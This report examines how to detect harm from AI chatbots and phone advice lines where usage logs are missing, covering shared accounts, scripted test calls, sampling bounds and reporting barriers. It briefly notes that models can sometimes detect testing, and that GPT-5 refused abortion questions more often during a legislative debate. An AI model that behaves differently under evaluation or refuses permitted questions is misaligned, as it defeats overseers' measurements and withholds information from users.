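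Meta argued that the many European companies that pay for the service would be subsidising OpenAI and other large firms. It appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Unless the court intervenes, the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area on 13 July, and people can use it there without an account (The Decoder, *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*).

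Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, updated on 15 October 2026, gives the current position:

| Where the user's number is registered | General-purpose assistants | Meta's charge to AI companies for replies |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | Allowed | None since 13 May 2026 |
| Brazil | Allowed | Per message |
| Türkiye | Allowed | None |
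| Everywhere else | Barred | Not applicable |

Meta is still enforcing the ban. *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 4 December email telling Twin, a Paris company, to stop sending ordinary replies outside those markets by 4 January 2027. The article relies on a photo of the email that Twin's chief executive posted online.

Zambia, Nigeria, Kenya and India all fall in the last row of the table, so the European order doesn't restore observation there. An auditor also can't treat WhatsApp data from 2025 and from late 2026 as a single series, because they cover different countries. Some people will appear twice in the newer data, once under a ChatGPT account they opened after the ban and once under a WhatsApp number they haven't linked to it.

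### The minimum record an operator should keep

Meta and OpenAI normally delete their copies of a conversation within 30 days, so by the time anyone learns of an injury, the operator may have the only remaining copy. To be able to investigate, an operator needs at least the following.

| Record | Use | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| A code for each phone number, made with a secret value | Connects a question about ibuprofen with a later one about swollen ankles | Also connects everything that different people ask on a shared phone |
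| Time, language, rough region and stated age group | Shows whom the service reaches | Can identify someone in a small community |
| The question as the model received it and the full answer | Lets a clinician judge the advice | May reveal HIV, pregnancy or violence at home |
| A small sample of voice recordings, kept briefly | Measures how often the software mishears | A voice can identify the speaker |
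| The model, instructions and filter in use | Helps staff reproduce the answer | None for the user |
| The subject of each discarded question | Shows which needs the service does not meet | Low, if staff delete the words and the code |
| How much of the answer the caller heard, or whether the message arrived | Identifies people who missed a warning | Low |
| Complaints, staff reviews and follow-up | Counts unsafe answers and corrections | Adds health details that the user may not have given before |

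The operator has to collect complaints itself, since even OpenAI's *AI phone support*, an automated line for OpenAI's own products, cannot submit a report.

The operator should keep the text for longer than 30 days, which is too short for cases like the bromide poisoning or a failed harvest. Six months would cover many such cases, but it would also give a thief, a police officer or a curious employee six times as much to read. The operator can reduce that risk by storing the list that connects codes to phone numbers separately and requiring two people to approve each use of it. It can keep monthly totals for years if it removes very small groups.

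The record also affects what people are willing to ask. Users told the GSMA that they felt safe with AVA partly because nobody could trace particular questions to their phone numbers. Viamo keeps profiles of repeat callers, so this can be true only if the profiles leave out the questions or staff can't link the profiles to phone numbers. But an operator can't promise this anonymity if it wants to phone people who received dangerous advice, because it would have to link their questions to their numbers.

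The operator should tell users that it keeps data from their conversations, in a short spoken notice or the first message of a chat, using words a 14-year-old would understand. It should also ask whether it is safe to call back. A husband may answer a call meant for a woman who asked about violence, so staff should not mention the subject until they know who is on the line. Some callers will hang up when they hear the notice. The operator can count them and, if there are many, keep less data or keep it for a shorter time.

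## Several people behind one phone or account

When several people share a phone or account, they also share its identifier, whether that is a login or a code made from the phone number. Even an operator with perfect records therefore can't tell how many people asked for advice or which of them the advice harmed.

### Forms of sharing

*Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) reports that women in South Asia own fewer phones and laptops than women elsewhere, and that relatives often expect them to share a phone and let others see what they do on it. The women studied in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh protected their privacy by locking phones or apps, deleting content, using private modes or avoiding some technology altogether. Questions that women delete or never ask are missing from the data, and an analyst can easily take their absence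 to mean that nothing is wrong.

In *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff*, Ahmed, Haque and colleagues (2019) contrast systemic device sharing in South Asia with incidental sharing in US families. Their earlier fieldwork in Bangladesh found that people who share phones still want privacy from one another. They also mention intermediated access, in which one person operates a device for someone else. If a shopkeeper types questions for customers, the account records the customers' problems in the shopkeeper's words. When a customer says she can't go on, the shopkeeper may type a question about tiredness.

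People share chatbot logins too. Alzahrani and Sharma (2026), in *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, interviewed 8 children, 13 parents and 10 teachers in Saudi Arabia and collected posts from Reddit and X. A seven-year-old told them she shared ChatGPT with her mother, brother and sister. Other children gave classmates their logins. Some people bought shared accounts through online shops or adverts on X, and one buyer reported finding a girl's photos and medical information in the chat history. Most of this evidence is anecdotal, so it shows that these practices exist but not how common they are.

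Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared an AI subscription, usually to ChatGPT, and interviewed 36. Family members were the most common partners (45%), followed by friends (26%) and coworkers (23%), while 8% shared with strangers. Respondents reported between 2 and 20 users per account, with an average of 2.91, and about a fifth didn't know the number. Some companies gave a whole department one login. Other people paid a subscription-sharing platform that typically put three to six strangers on an account, sometimes from different countries.

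Song and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and university forums, and they excluded minors and people who didn't share accounts. Their survey therefore can't show what proportion of accounts have several users or how children share them.

### Rates per account and rates per person

Suppose each user of an assistant has a 1% chance of being harmed in a given year, and three people share an account. The chance that all three avoid harm is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03%, so the chance that at least one is harmed is 2.97%. An analyst who treats the account as one person will report a rate almost three times too high.

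If k users each have an independent risk p, the account's risk is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But if a family all follow the same bad advice about storing food, they may all fall ill together, and the account's risk could stay close to a single user's risk of 1%.

Sharing distorts the estimated rate of harm more than the estimated number of people harmed. Suppose 800 accounts have one user each and 200 have three, making 1,400 people on 1,000 accounts. If each person has a 1% chance of being harmed, about 14 people will be, on about 14 different accounts. Dividing those 14 by the number of accounts gives a rate of 1.4%, although the rate per person is 1%. OpenAI's weekly estimates of distress probably have the same weakness, because OpenAI can count active accounts but not the people using them.

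To estimate the number of people from the number of accounts, an analyst needs the average number of users per account. A survey of users tends to overstate this average because accounts with more users have more potential respondents. If ten accounts have two users each and an eleventh has ten, the average account has 2.7 users, but the average answer from all 30 people would be 4.7. The Korean figure of 2.91 is an average over people, so the average shared account may well have fewer users.

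### Diluted alarms and false patterns

Sharing can also hide a person in trouble. Suppose five people use an account equally, and one of them shows distress in 30% of her conversations while the others show none. Distress then appears in 6% of the account's conversations. A service that flags accounts at 10% would flag hers if she had her own, but it would not flag the shared one.

The table gives both distortions for accounts of different sizes.

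| People on the account | Chance that at least one is harmed, at 1% each | Conversations showing distress, if one person shows it in 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.97% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 4.90% | 6% |

Classifiers also check messages one at a time, so an explicit message about suicide can still trigger a response on a shared account. Dilution by other people's messages matters for alarms that depend on a pattern across conversations.

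The service could count distressed conversations instead of using a percentage, but then busy accounts would set off false alarms. If each of the five people has 20 conversations a month, the woman has six distressed ones, enough to trigger an alarm set at five. A class of 30 pupils who share one login and each have 20 conversations a month has 600 in total. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, those six flags will trigger the same alarm even if every pupil is fine.

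People who know that others can read their chats may also hide signs of harm. Some of the Korean interviewees softened their wording, deleted chats, used temporary chats or opened free accounts for private questions. If the woman in the example moves four of her six distressed conversations to a free account, only 2 of the 96 conversations left on the shared account are distressed, or about 2%. The free account has only four conversations and appears to belong to a different, new user.

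Sharing can also create false patterns. The questions about ibuprofen and swollen ankles suggest a drug reaction only if they concern the same person. On a family account, the grandfather may have asked about ibuprofen and his pregnant granddaughter about her ankles. A reviewer who connects the two questions would investigate an injury that never happened, and could overlook a possible warning sign in her pregnancy.

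### Protections that reach the wrong person

A shared login can make OpenAI's age estimate less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*, the company defaults to the under-18 version of its service when it isn't confident about someone's age. When that happens on a family account, the parents get a service meant for teenagers.

If ChatGPT applies teen protections to an adult's account, the adult can remove them by verifying their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Verification may require an official ID or a selfie video, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported after adults complained of being misclassified. But verification proves only that one adult uses the account, so a mother who passes the check also removes the protections for a seven-year-old who uses her login.

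Parental controls don't solve this problem, because they link a parent's account to a separate account belonging to a teenager aged at least 13. A child who uses her mother's account has no account of her own to link.

Stored memory can also carry one user's details into another's answers. Tom's Guide's *Think twice before sharing your AI subscription* warns that chatbots keep prompts and, with memory switched on, remember preferences. If a teenager has told the assistant that he takes no medicines, it might assume the same of his grandmother when she asks about ibuprofen. An investigator who asks the same question from a new account would get a different answer and might conclude that the grandmother had misremembered.

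Voice lines can have this problem too. According to Deshpande, the Zambian service uses data from calls to inform its later answers. If a household shares a phone, a repeat caller's profile could combine several people, and a reply based on it might reveal what someone else had asked.

When people share an account, a crisis alert can similarly go to a contact whom the person in crisis didn't choose. Adults can add a Trusted Contact to their account for extra support, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Suppose a daughter writes about self-harm on her father's account and an alert goes to the contact he chose. The contact would probably ask the father how he was, hear that he was fine and dismiss the alert as a mistake. If she had written about violence by her father, the alert could put her in more danger.

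On accounts run by a company or a subscription-sharing platform, the owner may never use the assistant. A warning emailed to the owner may reach someone who handles invoices and does not know who wrote the message that triggered it.

Blocking an account affects everyone who uses it. If an operator uses one safety identifier per phone, a block would cut off the whole household, and OpenAI currently can't lift it. Strangers who split a subscription can also lose access because of what one of them does. If each of six people has a 1% chance of doing something that gets the account banned, each faces a 5.9% chance of losing it, and a ban will usually affect five people who did nothing wrong.

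### Ways to tell users apart

The least intrusive approach is to analyse each session (one call or conversation) separately. The woman's six distressed conversations would then stand out however many other people used the account. The operator needs no new information about anyone, so this adds little privacy risk. But it only gives a rate per conversation, so the analyst can't tell whether one person is getting worse or six people each had one distressed conversation. A single session can also include two people if they pass the phone between them.

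The service could also ask who is speaking, but people may not answer honestly when someone else can hear them. Alzahrani and Sharma interviewed the first child together with the parent, at the parent's request, and noticed that the child's answers mirrored the parent's. They interviewed the other children separately from their parents, which a service cannot arrange over a phone line.

It would often be more useful to ask a narrower question, such as "Is this medicine for you or for someone else?", and then ask the patient's age. The answers would help the model give suitable advice and let the analyst group cases by age, without anyone giving a name. But the questions take time on a metered call and add a health detail to the record. Some users already volunteer such details. One Korean interviewee started chats by stating their own field of study so that the answers would suit them, a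 habit they copied from a co-user.

Separate profiles would give the clearest records if people used them consistently. But according to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier research found that people in South Asia avoided separate accounts on shared phones because the accounts were hard to use. Logging out before handing the phone to a relative could also suggest distrust or a secret.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to avoid that signal with Nirapod, a photo app that has a shared gallery and a secret one behind the same login screen. The password determines which gallery opens, so a relative who knows the shared password can use the app without learning that the secret gallery exists. In a three-week trial, 21 people in Dhaka used the app, and most opened the secret gallery more than the shared one. Participants said they felt confident that their private photos were safe when they lent their phones.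 But they had trouble remembering two passwords and worried about typing the secret one by mistake in front of someone, though nobody did during the trial.

A chatbot could offer a similar hidden profile, but the trial, which involved a few smartphone owners and their photos, is weak evidence that it would work. Women were often under more pressure than men to reveal private data, and a husband who had heard of the feature could demand both passwords. Each profile would also create a history of one person's questions, which would reveal more than a mixed history if it leaked. Song and colleagues are wary of standard profiles because groups share in such different ways. They propose letting the person who wrote a conversation lock it, but have not tested the idea.

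Voice lines can also use software that judges whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Suppose five people make 20 calls each, and the software assigns 95% of calls to the right person and spreads its mistakes evenly over the others. The distressed woman's profile would contain 19 of her own calls and, on average, one of somebody else's. About 28.5% of the calls in it would show distress, close to the true 30%, so the alarm would sound. Real accuracy could be much lower on a poor line or among sisters who sound alike.

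An error rate that is acceptable for counting can still be dangerous when staff contact people. If staff discuss the one misassigned call with the woman, they reveal a relative's question to her. Comparing voices also requires the operator to keep recordings, or measurements taken from them, that could identify a speaker elsewhere. Alzahrani and Sharma list guessing a young person's age from their voice as a privacy risk in itself.

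### The case against identifying individuals

When several people use a phone, each can deny having asked a particular question. Some of the Zambian callers who shared a phone at home felt safer because nobody could trace particular questions to their numbers. A profile for each speaker would remove much of that protection, even without names, because a relative could often guess who had asked about contraception or violence.

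On a shared phone, even the record of a call can be dangerous. The Internet Democracy Project, an Indian digital rights group, quotes a speaker who said that women facing domestic violence who have only a family phone are nervous about calling a helpline, because its number stays on the phone and the next person to use the phone can call back.

Rules against reading other people's chats on a shared account offer little protection. Of the 36 people Song and colleagues interviewed, 30 admitted opening other people's chats. A married couple who shared an account disagreed about whether they were allowed to read each other's conversations. Some people preferred to share with strangers because they felt less self-conscious and had more privacy when the other users didn't know them.

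There are also good arguments for identifying individual users. Without identification, nobody can call back the person who heard the wrong dose, or notice that one caller's questions are becoming more desperate. It sometimes also helps when family members see each other's chats. One Saudi parent learned from a child's ChatGPT conversations that other children were bullying the child, and a Korean woman found out that her brother had gastroenteritis. But another child in the Saudi study was afraid of parents reading the chats, and that fear may stop a child from asking questions.

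Measuring harm requires much less identifying information than following up on it. To correct a rate per phone, an operator can ask a random sample of callers how many people use the line from that phone, without recording who asked what. Callers who want follow-up could choose a short code and enter it on later calls, so that the service linked only the calls they wanted linked. Some would forget the code and be counted again as new callers, but this overcount would be less harmful than letting a husband hear what his wife asked.

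The Zambian line covers many subjects, so an entry in the phone's call history doesn't reveal that someone asked about violence. A dedicated number would make those questions easier for the operator to count, but a woman who dialled it would leave evidence on the phone.

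## Testing and field studies where logs are missing

Investigators can look for harm without telemetry. The cheapest method is to put test questions to the service, and the most expensive is to follow thousands of people for months and compare those who use the service with those who don't.

### Test questions sent through the user's route

In a scripted test, investigators write questions that users might ask, prepare the correct answers, submit the questions to the service and have reviewers grade the replies. This detects wrong, incomplete and missing answers, including cases where a filter discards the question. It can't show how many users ask such questions or what they do with the replies.

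Election information is convenient to test because the correct answers are public. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 replies (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They compiled the answers to the ordinary voting questions from official sources before anyone marked a reply. Seven analysts marked those replies by hand, with help from a model's notes. A reply counted as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The analysts judged 71% of the English replies accurate and complete but only 55% of the Spanish ones, a gap that a test in English alone would have missed.

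Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a larger test that autumn. By late October, its contractor had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

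NPR reported on the test in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API instead of the website. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web.

Research comparing the API with the chatbot interface doesn't settle the dispute, because the difference between them varies in size and direction. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, so on their questions an API test would slightly overstate a chatbot's accuracy. But they had switched off web search in ChatGPT and Claude, and search probably matters most for questions about this year's deadlines.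 In Anthropic's test of over 600 election prompts, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. That test measured whether the models searched, and searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. De la Fuente's team had web search on, and through the API Sonnet 4.6 still gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of the ordinary English questions.

Whether a test uses the chat interface or the API can matter much more when a user is in distress. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. ChatGPT-4o referred this user to outside help 40 times more often in the ordinary chat interface than through the API. With ChatGPT-5 the differences were smaller, and the model behaved better through the API. Investigators therefore can't test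 one route and apply a standard correction to estimate results for the other.

The same argument arose in 2024. PBS reported that Meta dismissed an earlier test of voting answers as "meaningless" because it did not reproduce what users experience. In the Las Vegas Sun, the testers accepted that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots, but replied that other AI services also rely on those interfaces.

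A phone line such as Viamo's in Zambia is one of those services, so the ChatGPT website is the wrong thing to test. A test of the bare API would leave out Viamo's instructions and filter, the speech software and the quality of the line. The investigator has to call the number, because typed questions won't reveal speech recognition errors. People with local accents should make the calls from basic phones, sometimes in noisy places, and write down what they hear.

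If a health worker passes the assistant's answer on to a patient, the test has to include the worker. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) shows how to do this in a study of 20 community health workers from 12 villages in Rajasthan, India. Someone from a local non-profit handed each worker a phone, saying that a villager needed advice, and a colleague on the line played the villager from a script. The same kind of call could show whether a worker repeats an assistant's mistake or corrects it.

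Researchers need to repeat scripted tests because services change without notice. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a system that asks models the same questions every week. It found that GPT-5 refused questions about abortion more often while the Texas legislature was debating an abortion bill, then returned to normal a week later. A single test in either week would have missed the change. Models can also sometimes detect testing, as Rao and colleagues note, so the questions should sound like those of real users. The nonprofit took its voting questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

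A scripted test measures the error rate only on the tester's questions, and users may ask different ones. Where logs exist, they can show what users ask about. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. That is the share of conversations exposed to possible errors, but an investigator still needs a test with known answers to estimate how many went wrong. On a phone line without usable logs, only a sample of real calls can show which questions people ask.

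### A random sample held by the intermediary

An operator that keeps its conversations can let clinicians or farm advisers read a random sample of the exchanges from a given period. Two reviewers judge each exchange separately, then compare notes. They can find dangerous answers to questions that no tester would have thought of, but they can't see whether the user followed the advice, and they will miss anything the operator did not record.

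Suppose the reviewers find nothing harmful in n exchanges. If the true rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The table applies the rule to a line that has answered 614,000 questions, the number callers asked in Zambia.

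| Exchanges read, none harmful | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful answers that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 18,000 |
| 730 | 0.41% | about 2,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 60 |

Viamo sorted 730 of its questions by topic. Even if clinicians had read the answers to all 730 and found nothing wrong, up to about 2,500 harmful answers could remain, and that assumes the sample was random.

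If 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, reviewers need to read about 2,995 exchanges to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. They would probably find only a few, too few to say much about who receives such answers or why.

Two common problems raise the bound. Reviewers who catch only 80% of harmful answers need to divide it by 0.8, which raises it from 0.41% to 0.51% for 730 exchanges. Several exchanges with the same caller also provide less information than the same number with different callers, because the software may mishear one person every time. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of exchanges per caller and r measures how alike a caller's exchanges are. With ten exchanges per caller and an r of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 730 exchanges provide only as much information as about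 384 from different callers, and the bound rises from 0.41% to 0.78%. Sampling one exchange per caller avoids this second problem but gives less weight to people who call often.

### Household and phone surveys

Surveys can reach people who have given up on a service, or who use one whose operator won't cooperate. They are good at measuring how many people use each route and what they use it for, but they are poor at finding rare injuries and miss those that people never connected with the advice.

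In 2026, researchers at Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about friendship, including friendship with AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) gives the sample as more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, gives it as 15,925. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey at a single point in time can't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to it.

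Respondents answered online, so the survey almost certainly missed young people who have only a basic phone. It was also too small to measure rare harms well. It averaged about 1,000 respondents per country, enough to estimate the share with an AI companion to within about 3 percentage points if the sample was random. But only about 330 of them would have had an AI companion. If AI seriously harmed 1 in 1,000 such users, most national samples would include no harmed users.

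Interviewers can reach people without smartphones by calling random phone numbers or visiting random households. Phone interviews are cheaper, but on a shared phone the person who answers is often the one who controls it. An interviewer who visits can list everyone in the household, choose one person at random and talk to them alone. Visits take more time, but they can reach a grandmother who asks her grandson to call the line for her.

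Someone who dials a short code may not know that AI answers their questions, so the interviewer should ask about "a phone number or chat that answers your questions" and name the local services. Asking about illnesses or crop losses before sources of advice also helps, because people who are asked about AI first may search their memories for something to blame on it.

### Sentinel sites

A sentinel site is a clinic, school or village that records certain events closely so that researchers can notice problems early. The approach comes from disease surveillance. For AI harms, a clinic might ask every patient with a suspected medicine injury whether they had taken advice from a phone line, app or chatbot, and if so, what the advice was and when they got it. Asking this could have drawn attention to the man with bromide poisoning sooner. A school could record pupils who were in distress after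 using a companion chatbot, and a farming cooperative could record pesticide accidents.

Staff at these sites start from the injury, so they can find harm that no operator knew about, including harm to people who had someone else ask the AI for them. They miss people who never come to the clinic. Researchers also can't estimate a national rate from a few sites, especially if they chose those sites for their good roads and helpful staff.

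To tell whether the advice contributed to the injuries, the clinic needs to know how often patients without such injuries use the line. Suppose 12 of 60 patients with medicine injuries had called it in the week before they fell ill, compared with 20 of 200 patients with broken bones. The odds of having called are 12 to 48 in the first group and 20 to 180 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 4.9, which is consistent with anything from no link to a strong one.

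Even a precise ratio could mislead, because people who take medicines have more reason to ask about them. Someone may also call about swollen ankles because a tablet has already caused the swelling, so staff should record whether the call came before the first symptom. If the operator still has the advice, reading it may be more informative than the ratio.

### Following users and a comparison group

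The most expensive method is to follow people who use a service alongside similar people who don't, and record what happens to both groups. Of the five methods, only this one can measure the service's overall effect, including injuries it prevents and harm that nobody attributes to it, such as a clinic visit that came too late.

*Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a field trial of a WhatsApp assistant that gives smallholder farmers advice based on soil sensors and weather forecasts. Each site went through three 15-day phases: observation only, a dashboard of readings, and then the chatbot. Farmers had largely stopped looking at the dashboard by its second week but used the chatbot nearly every day.

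This is useful evidence about whether farmers will use such a service, but weak evidence about its safety. The chatbot came last at every site, so the researchers could not separate its effects from those of the season or of farmers getting used to the study. Forty-five days is also too short to observe most harvest failures. The assistant was designed for people with limited literacy, but it ran on WhatsApp, so it couldn't reach farmers whose phones have no internet access. PATH's Nigerian hotline doesn't require a smartphone, but its callers are health workers, not members of the public.

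A stronger design is possible because new services usually spread gradually. The operator draws lots to decide which villages get the line first. Researchers record injuries in all the villages and compare those that have the line with those still waiting. Drawing lots matters because people who choose to call a health line may already be sicker than their neighbours. Some advice will still reach the waiting villages through relatives, which makes the line's effect look smaller than it is.

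Rare harms need large groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares injured in the two groups. If the line raised medicine injuries from 1% to 2% a year, each group would need about 2,300 people. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, it would need about 7,700. Drawing lots by village increases these numbers, because neighbours share clinics, shops and rumours. With 50 people per village and an r of 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, and 2,300 becomes about 4,600 people in 92 villages for each group.

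Few charities can afford that. They also lose track of people who change their SIM card, move or die, and those people may be the ones the service harmed. The researchers should therefore calculate the results twice, assuming the best and then the worst outcomes for the missing people, as an auditor does for users no one observes.

### A small plan for a health line

Suppose a charity runs a health line in Zambia that answers 20,000 questions a month, half in Bemba and the rest in Nyanja and English. The charity has $25,000 and three months to find out how often the line gives dangerous advice. It can't afford a comparison group, but it can combine cheaper methods. The prices are invented for the example.

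| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write and translate 40 test questions with correct answers | 12 days at $150 | $1,800 |
| Make test calls | 720 at $4 | $2,880 |
| Review real exchanges | 3,000, each by two reviewers: 400 hours at $15 | $6,000 |
| Settle reviewers' disagreements | 40 hours at $25 | $1,000 |
| Interview callers by phone two weeks later | 400 at $8 | $3,200 |
| Record medicine injuries at clinics | 3 clinics at $1,000 | $3,000 |
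| Ethics review, training and secure storage | | $3,000 |
| Urgent callbacks and transport to care | | $4,120 |

**Test calls.** Each month a man and a woman ask all 40 questions in each of the three languages, which makes 720 calls over the study. Ten of the questions describe emergencies, such as heavy bleeding or suicidal thoughts, in which the line should refer the caller to a person who can help. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), which draws on five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, reports slow replies, especially by voice, and weak speech recognition and translation in less common languages. The test callers therefore time the silence before each answer and note whether the answer seems to address the question.

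Two nurses for each language review a random 1,000 exchanges in that language, from callers who agreed to recording. Each spends about five hours a week on this. They read the transcript and also listen to the original question, to catch misheard doses. They mark an answer as unsafe if following it could injure someone, and as life-threatening if it could kill them.

If they find no life-threatening answers, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3% for each language. For the whole line it is 0.15%, because all the undetected cases could be in Bemba, which has half of the traffic. Treating the 3,000 exchanges as a single random sample would give 0.1%, which is too low because only a third of them are in Bemba. A rate of 0.15% would still mean 90 life-threatening answers to the 60,000 questions asked over three months.

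**Alarm threshold.** The reviewers read 250 exchanges a week, and the charity investigates the whole line if five or more are unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe exchanges is 0.5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% in any week and 10% over the whole study. If the rate rises to 2%, the weekly chance of an alarm is 56%. A threshold of four would raise that to about 73%, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm over the whole study to 37%. If even one answer is life-threatening, staff phone the caller that day, provided the caller has agreed to callbacks, and the line stops answering questions on that subject until someone has fixed the problem.

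**Stopping rule.** The charity replaces all AI answers with recorded messages and a nurse's number if the alarm sounds two weeks in a row, or if reviewers find two life-threatening answers in one week. It restores the service only after the line has passed all 40 test questions in all three languages. If neither condition is met, the study ends at 3,000 reviews. A clean first month would not justify stopping early, because about 333 exchanges per language only bring the upper bound down to 0.9%.

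Interviewers phone a random sample of callers and ask whether they heard the whole answer, what they did and how they are now. If none of the 400 people interviewed reports an injury, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is 0.75%. That bound applies only to callers who answer the phone and agree to talk. Clinics may find some injured callers whom the interviews miss.

### Consent, payment and repeated study

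The line should ask for consent in the caller's language and answer the caller's question even if they refuse. Callers should be able to agree to a recording without agreeing to a callback, and vice versa. The operator can count refusals by language to see whom the sample leaves out.

Children are harder to study. Leaving them out would miss many of the callers in Zambia, but asking a parent's permission could reveal that a girl had asked about contraception. An ethics committee might let researchers review children's exchanges without names, and call a child back only if the child appears to be in danger.

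Test calls can deceive people too. A nurse who takes a call about an invented emergency may keep a real patient waiting, so testers should end the call as soon as the line transfers them. Staff should know in advance that test calls will happen at some point, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals. In the Rajasthan study, the scripted call and the interview and chatbot trial that followed all took up a health worker's time.

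Researchers should pay people for their time and phone costs whether or not they report a problem. Paying for each reported injury would encourage people to invent injuries, and a large payment can make it hard for a poor household to refuse to take part. Phone credit is convenient, but if the phone is shared, the family can learn from the credit message that someone took part. Interviewers can let people choose cash, later payment or no payment.

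The same few communities tend to carry most of this burden, because researchers return to places where a non-profit already knows the families. The Rajasthan researchers, for example, recruited participants through an organisation that works closely with health workers there. Repeated study also distorts the evidence, because villagers who have answered questions about dangerous advice three times may check a dose more carefully than people elsewhere, so their village will look safer than the rest of the country.

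Research teams can reduce the burden by sharing one survey, limiting how often anyone contacts a household, and moving to new villages each year while keeping one or two for comparison over time. They should tell each village what they found and what the operator changed. If an interviewer learns that someone is taking the wrong dose, the interviewer has to tell them at once, even though the correction may prevent an injury that the study was designed to count.

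## Why harmed people do not report and how to make reporting possible

A reporting channel is cheaper than looking for harm through interviews and test calls, but it works only if the harmed person, or someone close to them, comes forward. Most harms probably never lead to an incident report, a record anyone can make of harm or near-harm in which an AI system played a part.

### From swollen ankles to a report

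Suppose a health line in Zambia tells a woman that she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and a week later her ankles swell. Six things have to happen before anyone records the problem. She has to notice that the swelling is more than an effect of the heat and connect it with the advice. She has to know where to report it, be able to use that channel with the phone, credit and languages she has, and dare to do so. Whoever receives the report then has to understand it.

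The chance that someone records the harm is the product of the chances of passing each step, each calculated only among people who passed the earlier steps. The table starts with 1,000 harmed people and uses invented values.

| Step | Chance of passing | People left | Final reports if everyone passed this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | 0.5 | 500 | 10 |
| Connect it to the advice | 0.4 | 200 | 12.5 |
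| Know where to report | 0.2 | 40 | 25 |
| Be able to use the channel | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Dare to report | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Be understood | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

The result is five reports per 1,000 harms, or one in 200.

If an advertising campaign doubled the share of people who know where to report, 80 people would reach the fourth step instead of 40. Seven out of every eight would still drop out in the last three steps, so the total would rise only from five reports to ten. Doubling any other factor has the same effect. Telling people where to report helps most in this example because that chance can rise fivefold, from 0.2 to 1, while a chance of 0.5 can only double. But even if everyone knew, 975 of the 1,000 harms would go unrecorded.

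Changes that affect several steps do more. If an operator raised the chance of knowing where to report from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance of being able to report from 0.5 to 0.75, the total would rise sixfold, to 30. An interviewer who phones callers and asks about their health removes three steps, because the callers don't need to connect an illness to the advice, know where to report or find a way to do it. With the other values unchanged, the interviewer would learn of one in eight harms among the people reached.

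Even trained people can fail to recognise a harm, which is the first step in reporting it. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, a survey of health professionals, 43 of the 55 respondents who had never reported a drug reaction said they would have done so if they had ever recognised one. A caller has no such training, and some harms have no signs she could notice. If bad advice persuades her to put off seeing a doctor, she may never learn that an earlier visit would have helped.

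### What the labs' channels require

A signed-in ChatGPT user can report an answer in a few taps. OpenAI tells users to press the thumbs-down button under the message, choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. To report an injury that appears weeks later, the user has to find the old message first.

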